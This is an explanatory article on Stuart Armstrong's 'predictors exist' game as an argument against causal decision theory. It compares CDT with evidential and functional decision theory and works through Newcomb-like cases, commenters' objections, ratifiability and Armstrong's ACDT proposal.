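# “Predictors exist: CDT going bonkers... forever”: Stuart Armstrong's argument against causal decision theory

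## What is the game, and why was it proposed?

The “predictors exist” game is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of which choices are rational given what someone believes and wants. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, published it on 14 January 2020 on LessWrong, a discussion site for rationality and artificial intelligence, and on the Alignment Forum, its sister site for technical research. “Predictors exist: CDT going bonkers... forever” argues against causal decision theory (CDT).

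A player faces Omega, the usual name in these thought experiments for a very accurate predictor. The player can say "zero", say "one", or leave. If the player says the number Omega predicted, the player loses 1 unit of utility (a measure of how much the player values an outcome) and the game repeats. If Omega predicted the other number, the player gains 3 and the game ends. Leaving also ends the game, with no gain or loss.

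| | Omega predicts “zero” | Omega predicts “one” |
|---|---|---|
| Say “zero” | −1, play again | +3, game over |
| Say “one” | +3, game over | −1, play again |
| Leave | 0, game over | 0, game over |

Omega has a good model of this particular player and is always or nearly always right. It need not make its prediction before the player speaks, but the player's act must not cause the prediction. Armstrong even allows that Omega may already have seen the act, as long as it doesn't use what it saw to make the prediction.

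Leaving seems to be the sensible choice. Understanding why a CDT agent might not leave requires knowing CDT and the two rival theories Armstrong compared it with.

### Expected utility and three readings of “if”

All three theories tell an agent to maximise expected utility. The agent lists the states the world might be in, takes the utility of performing the act in each state, weights it by how probable that state is if the agent performs the act, and adds up:

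EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S)

The “if” is needed because the probabilities have to depend on the act in some way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. He forgets that studying makes passing more likely. The dispute is over what kind of dependence counts. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but the first toss has no influence on the second.

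Evidential decision theory (EDT) takes that kind of dependence into account. An EDT agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it, so P(S if A) is the ordinary conditional probability P(S | A). *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an EDT agent as asking which act would be the best news to hear about.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed its beliefs about everything the act cannot cause. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(S if A) becomes P(S | do(A)), which means setting A by intervention and updating only the probabilities of things causally downstream of it. The philosopher David Lewis had another version, EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(K and A), where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally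 on what it does. The probabilities P(K) stay the same while the agent compares its acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, CDT is the prevailing theory among people who distinguish it from evidential decision theory.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is much younger, and was developed outside academic philosophy by Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Levinstein and Soares later presented it in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), published in the *Journal of Philosophy*. An FDT agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including inside a predictor. The formula therefore replaces do(A) with do(FDT = A), an intervention on what the procedure returns. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and its predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and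 1048. Neither calculator influences the other, but it would be odd to imagine one showing a different sum while the other still shows 7336.

To weigh an act it will not choose, the FDT agent must suppose that a mathematical function has an output that it does not have. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objected that there are no good models of how to suppose the impossible. His paper grew out of his referee report on the 2017 paper. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this is an open problem, perhaps the largest one their theory has.

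In most situations, events correlate with an act only because the act causes them, and the three theories agree. They disagree when something else, such as a predictor, makes the act correlate with the state of the world.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the standard example in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left the box empty otherwise.

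If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an EDT agent calculates that taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so it takes one box. An FDT agent gets the same two values by reasoning that the predictor has a model of the agent's decision procedure, so a different output from the procedure would have meant a different prediction.

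A CDT agent reasons that the money is either already in the box or not. If the agent assigns probability p to the money being there, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever p is, so the agent takes both. Unfortunately, this choice is easy to predict, so the agent typically gets only $1,000.

The usual counterexample to EDT is the smoking lesion problem, from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a deadly cancer. An EDT agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke because abstaining wouldn't protect them from cancer. FDT treats the lesion differently from a predictor because the lesion contains no model of anyone's decision. Yudkowsky and Soares think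 the case is badly confused, since nobody in a population of EDT agents would smoke and the correlation would disappear. But the case still shows the purpose of CDT, which is to stop people from making sacrifices that would be good news but wouldn't cause anything good.

Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) gives the classic causalist explanation of why two-boxers miss out on the million. They never had a choice about whether to have it, because it was already absent when they chose. Lewis wrote that “the riches were reserved for the irrational.” A good enough predictor can, if so inclined, reward foolish choices, but the reward is no evidence about which choices are foolish. A causalist can also grant that it would be rational to cultivate a one-boxing disposition in advance, while insisting that taking one box once both are on the table gives up $1,000 for nothing.

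Lewis conceded that one-boxers need not accept even the general moral that a predictor can reward irrationality. By their standard, the rational choice is whichever one goes with the best expected result. If a predictor promised a million to anyone predicted to choose irrationally by that standard, the promise would give the rewarded act the best expected result and so make it rational, which contradicts the story. One-boxers can therefore consistently keep denying the moral, and Lewis, with some regret, declared a standoff.

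The dispute remains unsettled. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem can be rigged to favour a silly theory, for instance by paying people who always pick the alphabetically first option because that is their rule. They deny that Newcomb's predictor does this, because only the act it expects matters, not how the agent arrives at that act. Schwarz finds the advice of functional decision theory (FDT) insane in a related case about blackmail, but admits that neither side can prove its judgement right from neutral premises.

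### Death in Damascus

The other familiar case against CDT is Gibbard and Harper's *Death in Damascus* (1978), which borrows an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells him, “I am coming for you tomorrow.” The man flees to Aleppo, where Death turns up the next day and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

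To make this a decision problem, suppose that Death follows an appointment book, written weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and that the man dies only if the book lists the city he is in. If he expects to stay in Damascus, he has strong evidence that the book lists Damascus, so CDT favors going to Aleppo. But once he decides to go to Aleppo, he has strong evidence that the book lists Aleppo, so CDT favors staying in Damascus.

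This is not a tidy argument against CDT, because with a perfect predictor the man dies whatever theory he follows, so survival cannot distinguish the theories. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore add a price of $1,000 for the journey and value survival at $1,000,000. Their FDT agent accepts that Death will be wherever it goes, so it stays at home and saves the $1,000. The CDT agent may change its mind all night. On one proposal, by the philosopher James Joyce, it stops when both cities look equally good, which here means a 50.05% chance of staying and a 49.95% chance of fleeing. About half the time, then, it pays $1,000 for a journey that doesn't save it. This is a real disadvantage, but showing it requires a price for the journey, a value for survival and a rule for when deliberation stops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such instability as a sign that CDT needs extending, not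 as a refutation.

### A predictor and a way out

Many people don't accept that CDT does badly in Newcomb's problem, so Armstrong wanted another example in which it more clearly does. He also wanted the example to be easier to understand than Death in Damascus.

Armstrong's game resembles the second case, with "zero" and "one" in place of the two cities. If the player settles on either number, that is evidence that Omega has predicted it and that the other number would have won. Armstrong adds a third option, leaving, which is worth 0 whatever Omega predicts and is available in every round.

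This removes Lewis's defence of two-boxing, that the million was never on offer to the two-boxer. In Armstrong's game, every player can leave for zero, whatever decision theory they follow, so a player who stays and loses has turned down a better result. The two-boxer misses a fortune but ends the day $1,000 richer, whereas a player who has matched Omega ten times is down 10 units and could have been at zero.

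In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) explain why a voluntary loss is a stronger objection. No theory can guarantee the best result in every problem, because someone can always set up a problem that pays people simply for following a rival theory. But this doesn't provide a general way to make an agent lose money when it could have declined to play and lost nothing. Newcomb's problem doesn't easily provide one either, because a CDT agent who foresees the empty box will refuse to pay more than $1,000 to play. In the paper's central problem, the Adversarial Offer, a seller profits from a CDT buyer in much the same way as in Armstrong's game.

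They also have a practical reason. If CDT agents voluntarily give money to another party, that party has an incentive to set up the situation. This matters because someone who thinks one-boxing is correct might still stick with CDT on the grounds that nobody is ever likely to meet Newcomb's predictor. The first reason applies fully to Armstrong's version, but the second applies less well, because Omega gains nothing from a match and the player's losses go to nobody.

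The argument depends on whether the three kinds of agent would behave as Armstrong says. He claims that an EDT or FDT agent would soon realise that it cannot trick Omega, and would leave after a few tries. The few tries make sense if the agent starts out unsure how good Omega is at predicting it. Once convinced, the EDT agent expects to lose almost 1 unit conditional on saying either number. The FDT agent sees that whatever number its procedure returns, Omega's model of that procedure will almost certainly have returned the same one. Both agents therefore prefer to leave and get zero.

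The CDT agent, by contrast, never leaves, because whatever it believes about Omega's prediction, it thinks at least one of the two numbers has an even chance or better of winning. It can believe that Omega predicts everyone else perfectly, but according to Armstrong it can never learn that Omega is good at predicting its own choices, so it keeps playing and losing.

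## Why does a causal decision theorist keep playing?

A CDT agent stays because of a short calculation. Before it speaks, it gives some probability p to Omega having predicted "zero" and 1 − p to "one". Its choice doesn't cause the prediction, so it holds p fixed while it compares its options. Saying "one" wins with probability p and saying "zero" wins with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Call the larger one q. The better guess gains 3 with probability q and loses 1 otherwise, so it is worth

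3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1

Since q is at least 1/2, this is at least 1. Leaving is worth 0, so the agent plays.

For example, an agent with p = 0.7 values saying "one" at 1.8. Even its worse guess, "zero", is worth 0.2, which is better than leaving. Leaving would be better only if the agent gave each number less than a 1/4 chance of winning, which is impossible because the two chances add up to 1.

Suppose Omega can also predict "leave". This only makes playing look better, because if Omega has predicted "leave", saying either number proves it wrong. If the agent gives probability r to that prediction, the chances of winning with each number add up to 1 + r. The better chance is at least (1 + r)/2, so playing is worth at least 1 + 2r. Oesterheld and Conitzer take the same step in their Adversarial Offer, where a seller who expects the buyer to buy nothing puts money in both boxes. An awkward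 consequence is that the surer a CDT agent is that it will leave, and that Omega has foreseen this, the more it expects to gain by staying.

### The agent is not trying to be random

Armstrong explained in the comments on *ACDT* (2020), a follow-up post that proposes a modified CDT, that the CDT agent has to treat Omega as a process disconnected from its own actions, so it picks whichever number it thinks Omega is less likely to have predicted. If there is a tie, it says "zero". The agent is therefore deterministic, and would see no need for a source of randomness if someone gave it one. Armstrong was correcting Rohin Shah, who had described the agent as trying to randomise in a draft summary for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI alignment research. The mistake is easy to make because a player with a fair coin that Omega couldn't predict would also expect to gain 1 per round.

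This matters because a deterministic agent is just what Omega can predict. Suppose Omega is perfect, and the agent estimates the next prediction from past ones by Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary "zero" and one imaginary "one" to the record:

| Round | Agent's probability that Omega predicts “zero” | Agent says | Agent's expected gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | “zero” | 1.00 | −1 |
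| 2 | 2/3 | “one” | 1.67 | −1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | “zero” | 1.00 | −1 |
| 4 | 3/5 | “one” | 1.40 | −1 |

After four rounds the agent has lost 4 units, though it expected to gain about 5. A cleverer agent might notice that the predictions alternate, expect "zero" in round five, and say "one". But Omega's model of the agent would include this reasoning, so Omega would predict "one".

Shah left the randomising out of the published summary and explained instead that the agent sees no link between its choice and a prediction Omega has already made. Armstrong was happy with this version, but reminded Shah that the prediction needn't come before the choice. For example, Omega might scan the player on Monday, not hear the player's answer on Tuesday, and on Wednesday use Monday's scan to work out its prediction. CDT treats that prediction as fixed, just as it would one made before the choice.

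### What the rounds actually cost

Suppose Omega's accuracy is a in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds, and the player has no unpredictable coin. A player who stays until the first win loses a/(1 − a) rounds on average before it comes. The average total is therefore

3 − a/(1 − a)

which is negative whenever a is above 3/4.

| Omega's accuracy | Average losses before the win | Average total |
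|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | +2 |
| 75% | 3 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | −6 |
| 99% | 99 | −96 |
| 100% | endless | endless loss |

Only a perfect predictor can make the losses endless. Against a 99% predictor, the player will eventually win, but the chance of having won reaches 50% only after 69 rounds, and a player who wins on the 69th round finishes 65 units down. To finish ahead, the player has to win within the first three rounds, and the chance of that is about 3%.

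The 3/4 threshold depends on the size of the prize. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that in their problem any accuracy better than chance is enough, if the seller adjusts the amount in the boxes. The same is true of Armstrong's game. Suppose Omega is right only 60% of the time and a win is worth 1.2 instead of 3. The CDT agent still values its better guess at 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1 or more, so it plays. But it loses 0.12 per round on average, since 0.4 × 1.2 − 0.6 = −0.12. So the argument doesn't need a nearly infallible Omega, although an infallible one makes the failure easier to see.

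### What can the agent learn?

A CDT agent can learn that Omega is good at predicting its choices, so Armstrong's claim that it never can is too strong if taken literally. In the version of CDT that Yudkowsky and Soares formalise, the agent updates on its observations in the ordinary Bayesian way. After fifty losses, it can record that all fifty predictions were correct and come to believe that Omega predicts it correctly 99% of the time.

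A CDT agent can't use its belief in Omega's accuracy to value the act it is considering, because the act doesn't cause the prediction. Suppose the agent believes Omega is 99% accurate and thinks itself equally likely to say either number. It then thinks Omega is equally likely to have predicted either. When it considers saying "zero", it still uses that 50% and gets a value of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 = 1. An EDT agent with the same beliefs uses the 99% instead and gets 0.01 × 3 − 0.99 = −0.96, so it leaves.

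Knowing itself better can make the CDT agent more confident. If it is 90% sure that it will say "zero", it should be about 89% sure that Omega has predicted "zero". It therefore values saying "one" at about 2.57 and says "one", which Omega has almost certainly predicted.

Once the agent has spoken, it can treat its act as one more observation, so even before it hears the result it thinks it has only a 1% chance of having won. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe the same reversal in their buyer, who adopts the seller's view of the deal as soon as he has paid his dollar. A CDT agent also treats its own future choices like any other uncertain event, so it can expect to lose tomorrow's round and might even pay today to avoid it. The agent applies its 99% belief to every round except the one in which it is currently choosing.

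A causalist can reply that this is how CDT is supposed to work, since the same rule stops an agent from giving up smoking over a lesion that it has or lacks whether or not it smokes. But then 4q − 1 isn't a forecast of the agent's score, and it stays at 1 or above however bad the agent's results are.

Other kinds of learner do correct themselves here. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that repeatedly faces a simplified Adversarial Offer. One option always pays 1/2. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise, so it pays 0 whenever the agent takes it. In each round the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward.

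Oesterheld and colleagues require two things of this agent. Its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. It must also test any strategy whose expected reward keeps exceeding the agent's estimates, and may keep rejecting that strategy only if its rewards in the tests fall further and further short of what it expected. Consider the strategy "choose the safe option and expect 1/2". The safe option always gives exactly 1/2, so the agent can reject this strategy only finitely many times. After that, the agent's estimates are always at least 1/2, so its average reward must also be at least 1/2 in the long run. Since the risky option never gives a reward when taken, the agent must take the safe one in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

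If we treat the CDT player's valuations as estimates, they fail the first demand badly. Against a perfect Omega, the player expects at least +1 and gets −1, an error of at least 2 in every round. But a causalist needn't accept the demand, because it concerns only the rewards of acts the agent performs, while CDT also considers what the other acts would have caused. The learner in this theory generally chooses as EDT recommends, and learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem. The guarantee also holds only in the long run, so it doesn't limit how many rounds the learner loses first.

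### Does it really go on forever?

The value 4q − 1 counts a loss as −1 unit and nothing more. But a loss also leads to another round, and an agent that can predict its own future choices should take that into account. The calculation below, which does so, is not in Armstrong's post.

Suppose that the agent expects that losing now would lead to k more losing rounds before it left. A loss then costs 1 + k, and playing is worth

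3q − (1 − q)(1 + k) = 4q − 1 − (1 − q)k

At q = 1/2, this is 1 − k/2, which is zero at k = 2 and negative for larger k. So if a CDT agent thinks the two predictions equally likely and expects to play and lose more than two further rounds, it leaves now. This is consistent with CDT because the agent uses Omega's accuracy only to predict later rounds. If its belief is more lopsided, k must be larger before it leaves. At q = 0.9, k has to exceed 26.

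The player will eventually win against an imperfect Omega, so the agent should replace −k with the average total from the previous table. At q = 1/2, the agent leaves if that total is below −2, which happens when Omega's accuracy is above 5/6. When the accuracy is between 3/4 and 5/6, even this far-sighted agent plays, although players lose units on average.

An agent could keep playing forever if it valued each round on its own, as Armstrong's calculation does. It could also do so if it looked ahead but always expected to leave next time. Then k is 0 and playing is worth at least 1, so the agent stays for one more round and reasons the same way again. Its expectation that it will leave has to be wrong every time, and its record of having stayed ought to make it suspicious of that expectation.

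An agent that always foresaw its later choices correctly couldn't keep playing indefinitely. Suppose it faces a perfect Omega that predicts only "zero" or "one", and the agent thinks the two predictions are equally likely in each round. If it will leave in the next round, it plays now. If it will play one more round after this one and then leave, playing now is still worth 1/2. With two more rounds to come it is indifferent, and with three it leaves. It can therefore lose at most 3 units.

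Leaving is harder to justify if Omega can also predict "leave". If the agent gives that prediction a probability of 1/2, q rises to at least 3/4, and k has to exceed 8 before leaving looks better. At a probability of 0.9, k has to exceed 56. An agent certain that Omega had predicted "leave" would see no risk in staying, however many losses would follow a wrong guess.

Armstrong's claim that the agent keeps playing forever therefore depends on how the agent thinks about its own future as well as on CDT. If the game stopped after one round, k would be 0 however the agent thought about its future, and a CDT agent would still turn down a guaranteed 0 to bet against a predictor that it believes is right about it 99% of the time.

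## Is the fault in the theory or in the agent's picture of the world?

Several readers of Armstrong's post thought the losing agent was simply misinformed. One of them, Dagon, asked why anyone would discuss an agent too stupid to notice its own results. Dagon argued that a sensible CDT agent would apply Bayes' theorem to its losses and doubt that it could trick Omega. The agent could even assume that Omega cheats by changing the result after hearing the answer, which would be enough to make the agent leave.

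Dagon is right that this belief would be enough. If speaking causes the match, both numbers are worth −1 and CDT recommends leaving. But the losses don't give the agent much reason to believe it. A perfect cheat and a perfect predictor produce exactly the same run of losses, so Bayes' theorem leaves the odds between them where they started. Suppose the agent gives cheating a probability of c, and otherwise thinks the two predictions equally likely. Playing is then worth

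(1 − c) × 1 + c × (−1) = 1 − 2c

and the agent leaves only if c is above 1/2. (This calculation is not in the thread.) If Omega handed over its prediction in a sealed envelope before each round, few agents would be that suspicious. Those that were would be leaving because of a false belief. As one reply in the thread put it, CDT starts with an accurate map of the world and then breaks it, and would do better with an inaccurate one.

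Dagon also suggested that the agent should recognise its intention, rather than its act, as the cause of the prediction, and control its intention. This works before Omega scans the player, when a CDT agent would choose to become someone who leaves. After the scan, the intention that Omega read is in the past, so CDT holds it fixed along with the prediction.

### The same beliefs, a different choice

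How badly a CDT agent does can depend on how the options are presented, even when its beliefs stay the same. We shouldn't expect that if bad beliefs were the problem. Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?* describes a close relative of Armstrong's game called the Frustrater. An agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. If a reliable predictor expected the agent to take one box, the other box contains $100. If the predictor expected the agent to take the envelope, each box contains $50. The two boxes always hold $100 between them, so a CDT agent values at least one of them at $50 or more and never takes the envelope.

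But Spencer and Wells note that CDT recommends the envelope if the agent must first decide whether to take it or give it up, and only then choose a box. The same happens in Armstrong's game if the player first decides whether to leave or to commit to saying a number. The number is then a future choice, and a CDT agent does apply its belief in Omega's accuracy to its future choices, so it leaves. If it has all three options at once, it plays, even though its beliefs about Omega are the same.

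Spencer and Wells point out that the two-stage version is a different decision problem, so it doesn't rescue CDT in the original. Foresight makes things worse in another version, Spencer's Two Rooms, which *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) discusses. One room contains $35 and the other contains the Frustrater. If the predictor is right 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly, a CDT agent expects that it would take a box in the second room and get about $7.50 on average. It therefore takes the $35, although it could have entered the other room and taken the $40 envelope.

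Someone in the thread suggested, charitably, that a CDT agent need not believe its choice is free of all prior causes, but acts as if it were because it considers that rational. Dagon thought acting this way without the belief was worse than having the belief.

### Are the cases too contrived to matter?

Dagon also complained that making CDT fail takes a lot of hypothetical setup. Someone who uses Euclidean geometry to bet on the circumference of circles does very well on flat ground and needn't worry that a magic being might put a circle on a curved surface.

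Another commenter replied that people predict one another all the time, and that moderately accurate predictors are enough to cause trouble for CDT. People pay workers in advance, for example, because they expect them to do the job. The point about accuracy is correct, since even a 60% accurate Omega can make a CDT agent lose if the prize is small enough. But the everyday examples are weaker, because a worker who wants to be hired again, fears a lawsuit or cares about the employer has an ordinary causal reason to do the job.

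Spencer and Wells offer a more careful everyday case. A commuter can take either of two highways or a ferry. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but which is which varies from day to day. Commuters think alike, so whichever highway this one picks will probably be the crowded one. The choice is therefore correlated with the outcome as it would be if there were a predictor. But with those travel times, a CDT commuter who thinks each highway equally likely to be the fast one takes the ferry, because the chance of a small gain doesn't make up for an equal chance of a large loss. To guarantee that CDT rejects the ferry, the fast highway must save more time than the slow one wastes. Realistic cases of this kind may well exist, but they need suitable payoffs as well as the correlation.

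### Deliberating until nothing changes

Another commenter argued that Armstrong was blaming CDT for something outside decision theory. A decision theory takes a picture of the world and returns an act, and building the picture is a separate job. In the commenter's account, the agent leans towards "one", realises that Omega will have foreseen this, switches to "zero", realises the same thing again, and walks away because it never reaches a stable prediction. As a test, the commenter proposed removing the stakes and asking any agent, whatever its theory, to say the opposite of what Omega predicts it will say. The commenter concluded that the failure can't be CDT's because no agent can do this.

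The test doesn't show this, because an agent that can't name the number can still think "zero" and "one" are equally likely. Reflecting more gives it no reason to change its mind. An EDT agent can't name the number either, but it leaves anyway because it only needs to know that it will probably match.

The commenter later found that philosophers call the underlying idea ratifiability. An act is ratifiable if CDT still ranks it best once the agent is sure of performing it. The commenter cited Joyce's *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (2011), which defends CDT against a set of counterexamples by the philosopher Andy Egan. In the best known of these, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them and doubts that he is one, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. CDT seems to tell him to press it.

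Joyce replied that Egan makes the agent commit too early. Paul's inclination to press the button is evidence about whether he is a psychopath, and CDT requires him to use all his evidence about what his acts would cause. He should therefore keep deliberating until further thought changes nothing. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, had also developed a deliberational decision theory to escape this sort of instability. Unlike Arntzenius, Joyce thought CDT didn't need amending, because it already required this deliberation.

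Solomon sets out the procedure as a loop:

1. Calculate the expected utility of every option from current beliefs.
2. Become more confident of choosing the best one.
3. Update beliefs about the world to reflect that change.
4. Repeat until nothing moves.

It works fairly well for Paul. Solomon gives death a utility of −1,000 and a world without psychopaths a utility of 100. Paul starts out 5% sure that he is a psychopath, so pressing has an expected utility of 45. But as he leans towards pressing, he thinks it more likely that he is a psychopath, and he ends up only about 5% likely to press.

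In Armstrong's game, the same procedure pushes the agent away from the safe option. The following calculation is not in the thread or in Joyce's paper. Suppose Omega is perfect and can also predict "leave". Let x be the agent's probability that it will say "zero", and y its probability that it will say "one". Then "zero" is worth −x + 3(1 − x) = 3 − 4x, "one" is worth 3 − 4y, and leaving is worth 0.

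| Chance of “zero” | Chance of “one” | Chance of leaving | Value of “zero” | Value of “one” | Value of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No single act is ratifiable. An agent sure of saying "zero" would rather say "one", an agent sure of saying "one" would rather say "zero", and an agent sure of leaving would rather say either number. Deliberation could stop with some chance of leaving only if saying each number were worth 0 or less. That would require x and y both to be at least 3/4, which is impossible. Deliberation can stop only at x = y = 1/2, where saying either number is worth 1, so deliberation alone doesn't make the agent leave.

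It does help an agent that also considers later rounds. If losing now would lead to k more losses, the numbers are worth 3 − (4 + k)x and 3 − (4 + k)y. When k is above 2, the agent leaves with probability (k − 2)/(k + 4) at the resting point. If it expects to reach the same resting point in every later round, k is about 3.6 and it leaves with a probability of about 22% each time. Against a perfect Omega, it loses about 3.6 units on average before leaving. That is much better than losing forever, but worse than the zero it would get by leaving at the start.

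Solomon finds the same pattern in the Frustrater, where deliberation drives the chance of taking the envelope down to 0. He defends CDT by arguing that people who want the envelope are expressing risk aversion. He uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak in which a cautious agent gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome, for example by squaring that probability. With that rule and a 90% accurate predictor, deliberation ends with the agent about 85% sure of taking the envelope. Causalists who think such caution is irrational can also dismiss the wish for the envelope.

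In Armstrong's game, squaring the probability of winning makes playing worth −1 + 4 × (1/2)² = 0 when the two predictions are equally likely, so the cautious agent is indifferent between playing and leaving. If the prize rises from 3 to 10, playing is worth 1.75 and the agent plays, even though a perfect Omega will still beat it every time. Caution therefore seems to be the wrong explanation for leaving. The reason to leave is that the agent will lose, whatever the size of the prize.

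One could try forbidding every unratifiable act. Spencer and Wells reject this because it would forbid all three options in the Frustrater. They propose that an agent must follow CDT only if it can know which option CDT ranks best and would still know this after deciding to take that option. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem passes this test, but nobody passes it in the Frustrater or in Armstrong's game. A causalist could therefore take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and still leave Armstrong's game. This combination is attractive, but in *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer combine Newcomb's problem with the Frustrater to show how difficult it is to defend both choices together.

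### Letting the agent draw its own arrows

Armstrong had posted his own repair by 15 January 2020, the day after the original post. A CDT agent represents its situation as a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. When it considers an act, it cuts the arrows leading into its decision. In *ACDT*, Armstrong has the agent do this and then add possible arrows from the decision to every other part of the graph. The agent learns from experience which graph is right and chooses as CDT would on that graph.

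A new arrow could represent backward causation or a predictor. The agent takes no position on which, and the arrow doesn't have to stand for a physical cause. Armstrong admits that adding these arrows looks gratuitous, but argues that cutting the incoming arrows was gratuitous too. He adds that people learned about causality from experience, and would think of it differently if predictors like Omega were common.

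In the predictors exist game, the important arrow runs from what the player says to what Omega predicts. Armstrong says that the agent learns this arrow after a few rounds and leaves. The number of rounds depends on how likely the agent thinks the arrow is at the start. Suppose it gives a 1% chance to a graph with the arrow, in which Omega matches it 99% of the time. Without the arrow, it expects a match by coincidence half the time. Each loss then multiplies the odds in favour of the arrow by 0.99/0.5, or almost 2. The agent leaves once it thinks the arrow is slightly more likely than not, which takes seven losses, or 21 if it starts at one in a million.

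This works only if the agent compares the graphs after cutting them. The uncut graph, in which the player's way of thinking influences both the act and the prediction, explains the losses without any extra arrow. An agent that judged the graphs before cutting them could learn everything about Omega and still keep playing. So ACDT looks like a way to give the agent a better picture of the world, but it also changes how the agent uses that picture to evaluate its acts.

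A commenter on the ACDT post had made a similar point about AIXI, an idealised agent that learns a model of its environment. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, AIXI would learn that taking one box makes the money appear. The commenter wrote that one could call AIXI a CDT agent, but that the "causal" relationships it learns aren't those of physics. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also argues that the fault is in the causal picture, since CDT and EDT both fail to capture the causal structure of Newcomb's problem.

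Learning causal arrows from experience is harder in XOR blackmail. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter demanding $1,000 only if she either has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay. She receives the letter. Under EDT she should pay, because paying would be evidence that the house is fine, but under CDT she shouldn't, because paying has no effect on whether she has termites.

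An ACDT agent has to consider a causal arrow from paying to termites. If it looks only at people who received letters, that arrow fits the data perfectly, because everyone who paid had a sound house and everyone who refused had termites. To learn that paying doesn't prevent termites, it also needs to know about people who received no letter. Suppose 1% of houses have termites. People who would pay lose $10,000 on average to termites and another $990 to the blackmailer, while people who would refuse lose only the $10,000. Armstrong expects the agent to learn eventually that its decision affects the letter and not the termites, and to refuse, but he concedes that it may need more evidence than in other problems.

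ACDT doesn't pay in the counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin and, on tails, asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth $4,950 on average. But the agent decides only on tails, so on heads there is no decision to draw an arrow from. The agent could learn to pay if it faced this problem often enough, though Armstrong considers that too much of a hack. He thinks it more natural to draw the arrows from the agent's whole policy, or from its code.

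The need for experience is also the main limitation in Armstrong's own game. An ACDT agent that meets Omega only once, with no relevant experience, bets against it just as a CDT agent does. Watching Omega beat other players helps only after the agent has learned that their results are evidence about its own. Armstrong suggests speeding this up by giving the agent priors that make it accept an arrow as soon as it sees the kind of evidence that would convince us that a predictor was accurate, though this leaves much of the problem to whoever chooses the priors.

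### What happens to agents that learn by trial and error?

Armstrong invited readers to train a neural network to behave like ACDT. Many ordinary learning algorithms already avoid the endless losses, because they estimate the value of an act from the rewards that followed it in the past. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) tried unmodified reinforcement learning on Newcomb's problem and found that it settled on the choice with the highest expected utility.

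*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, a 2021 conference paper by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, explains when this should happen. If the predictor foresees the act itself with a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise unpredictably, as in Armstrong's game, the problem is an ordinary one for reinforcement learning. Against an accurate Omega, a learner that keeps saying "zero" eventually finds that leaving is better.

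Their theorems cover a different kind of predictor, which knows the agent's policy (its probabilities of choosing each act) but not which act it will choose. They prove that if a learner settles on a policy, its value estimates become accurate, and it ends up choosing only the acts it values most, then that policy must be ratifiable. In this version of Newcomb's problem, such a learner can't settle on taking one box, although that would earn it the most.

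Bell and colleagues' results apply to a version of Armstrong's game in which each round stands alone and Omega draws its prediction from the player's probabilities, though their paper doesn't discuss the game. The values are again 3 − 4x, 3 − 4y and 0, so the only policy a learner can settle on is to say each number half the time. Against this weaker Omega, that policy does earn 1 per round. The best policy is to say each number 3/8 of the time and leave 1/4 of the time, which earns 1.125 because Omega sometimes predicts "leave" when the player speaks. But a learner can't settle on this policy because it isn't ratifiable.

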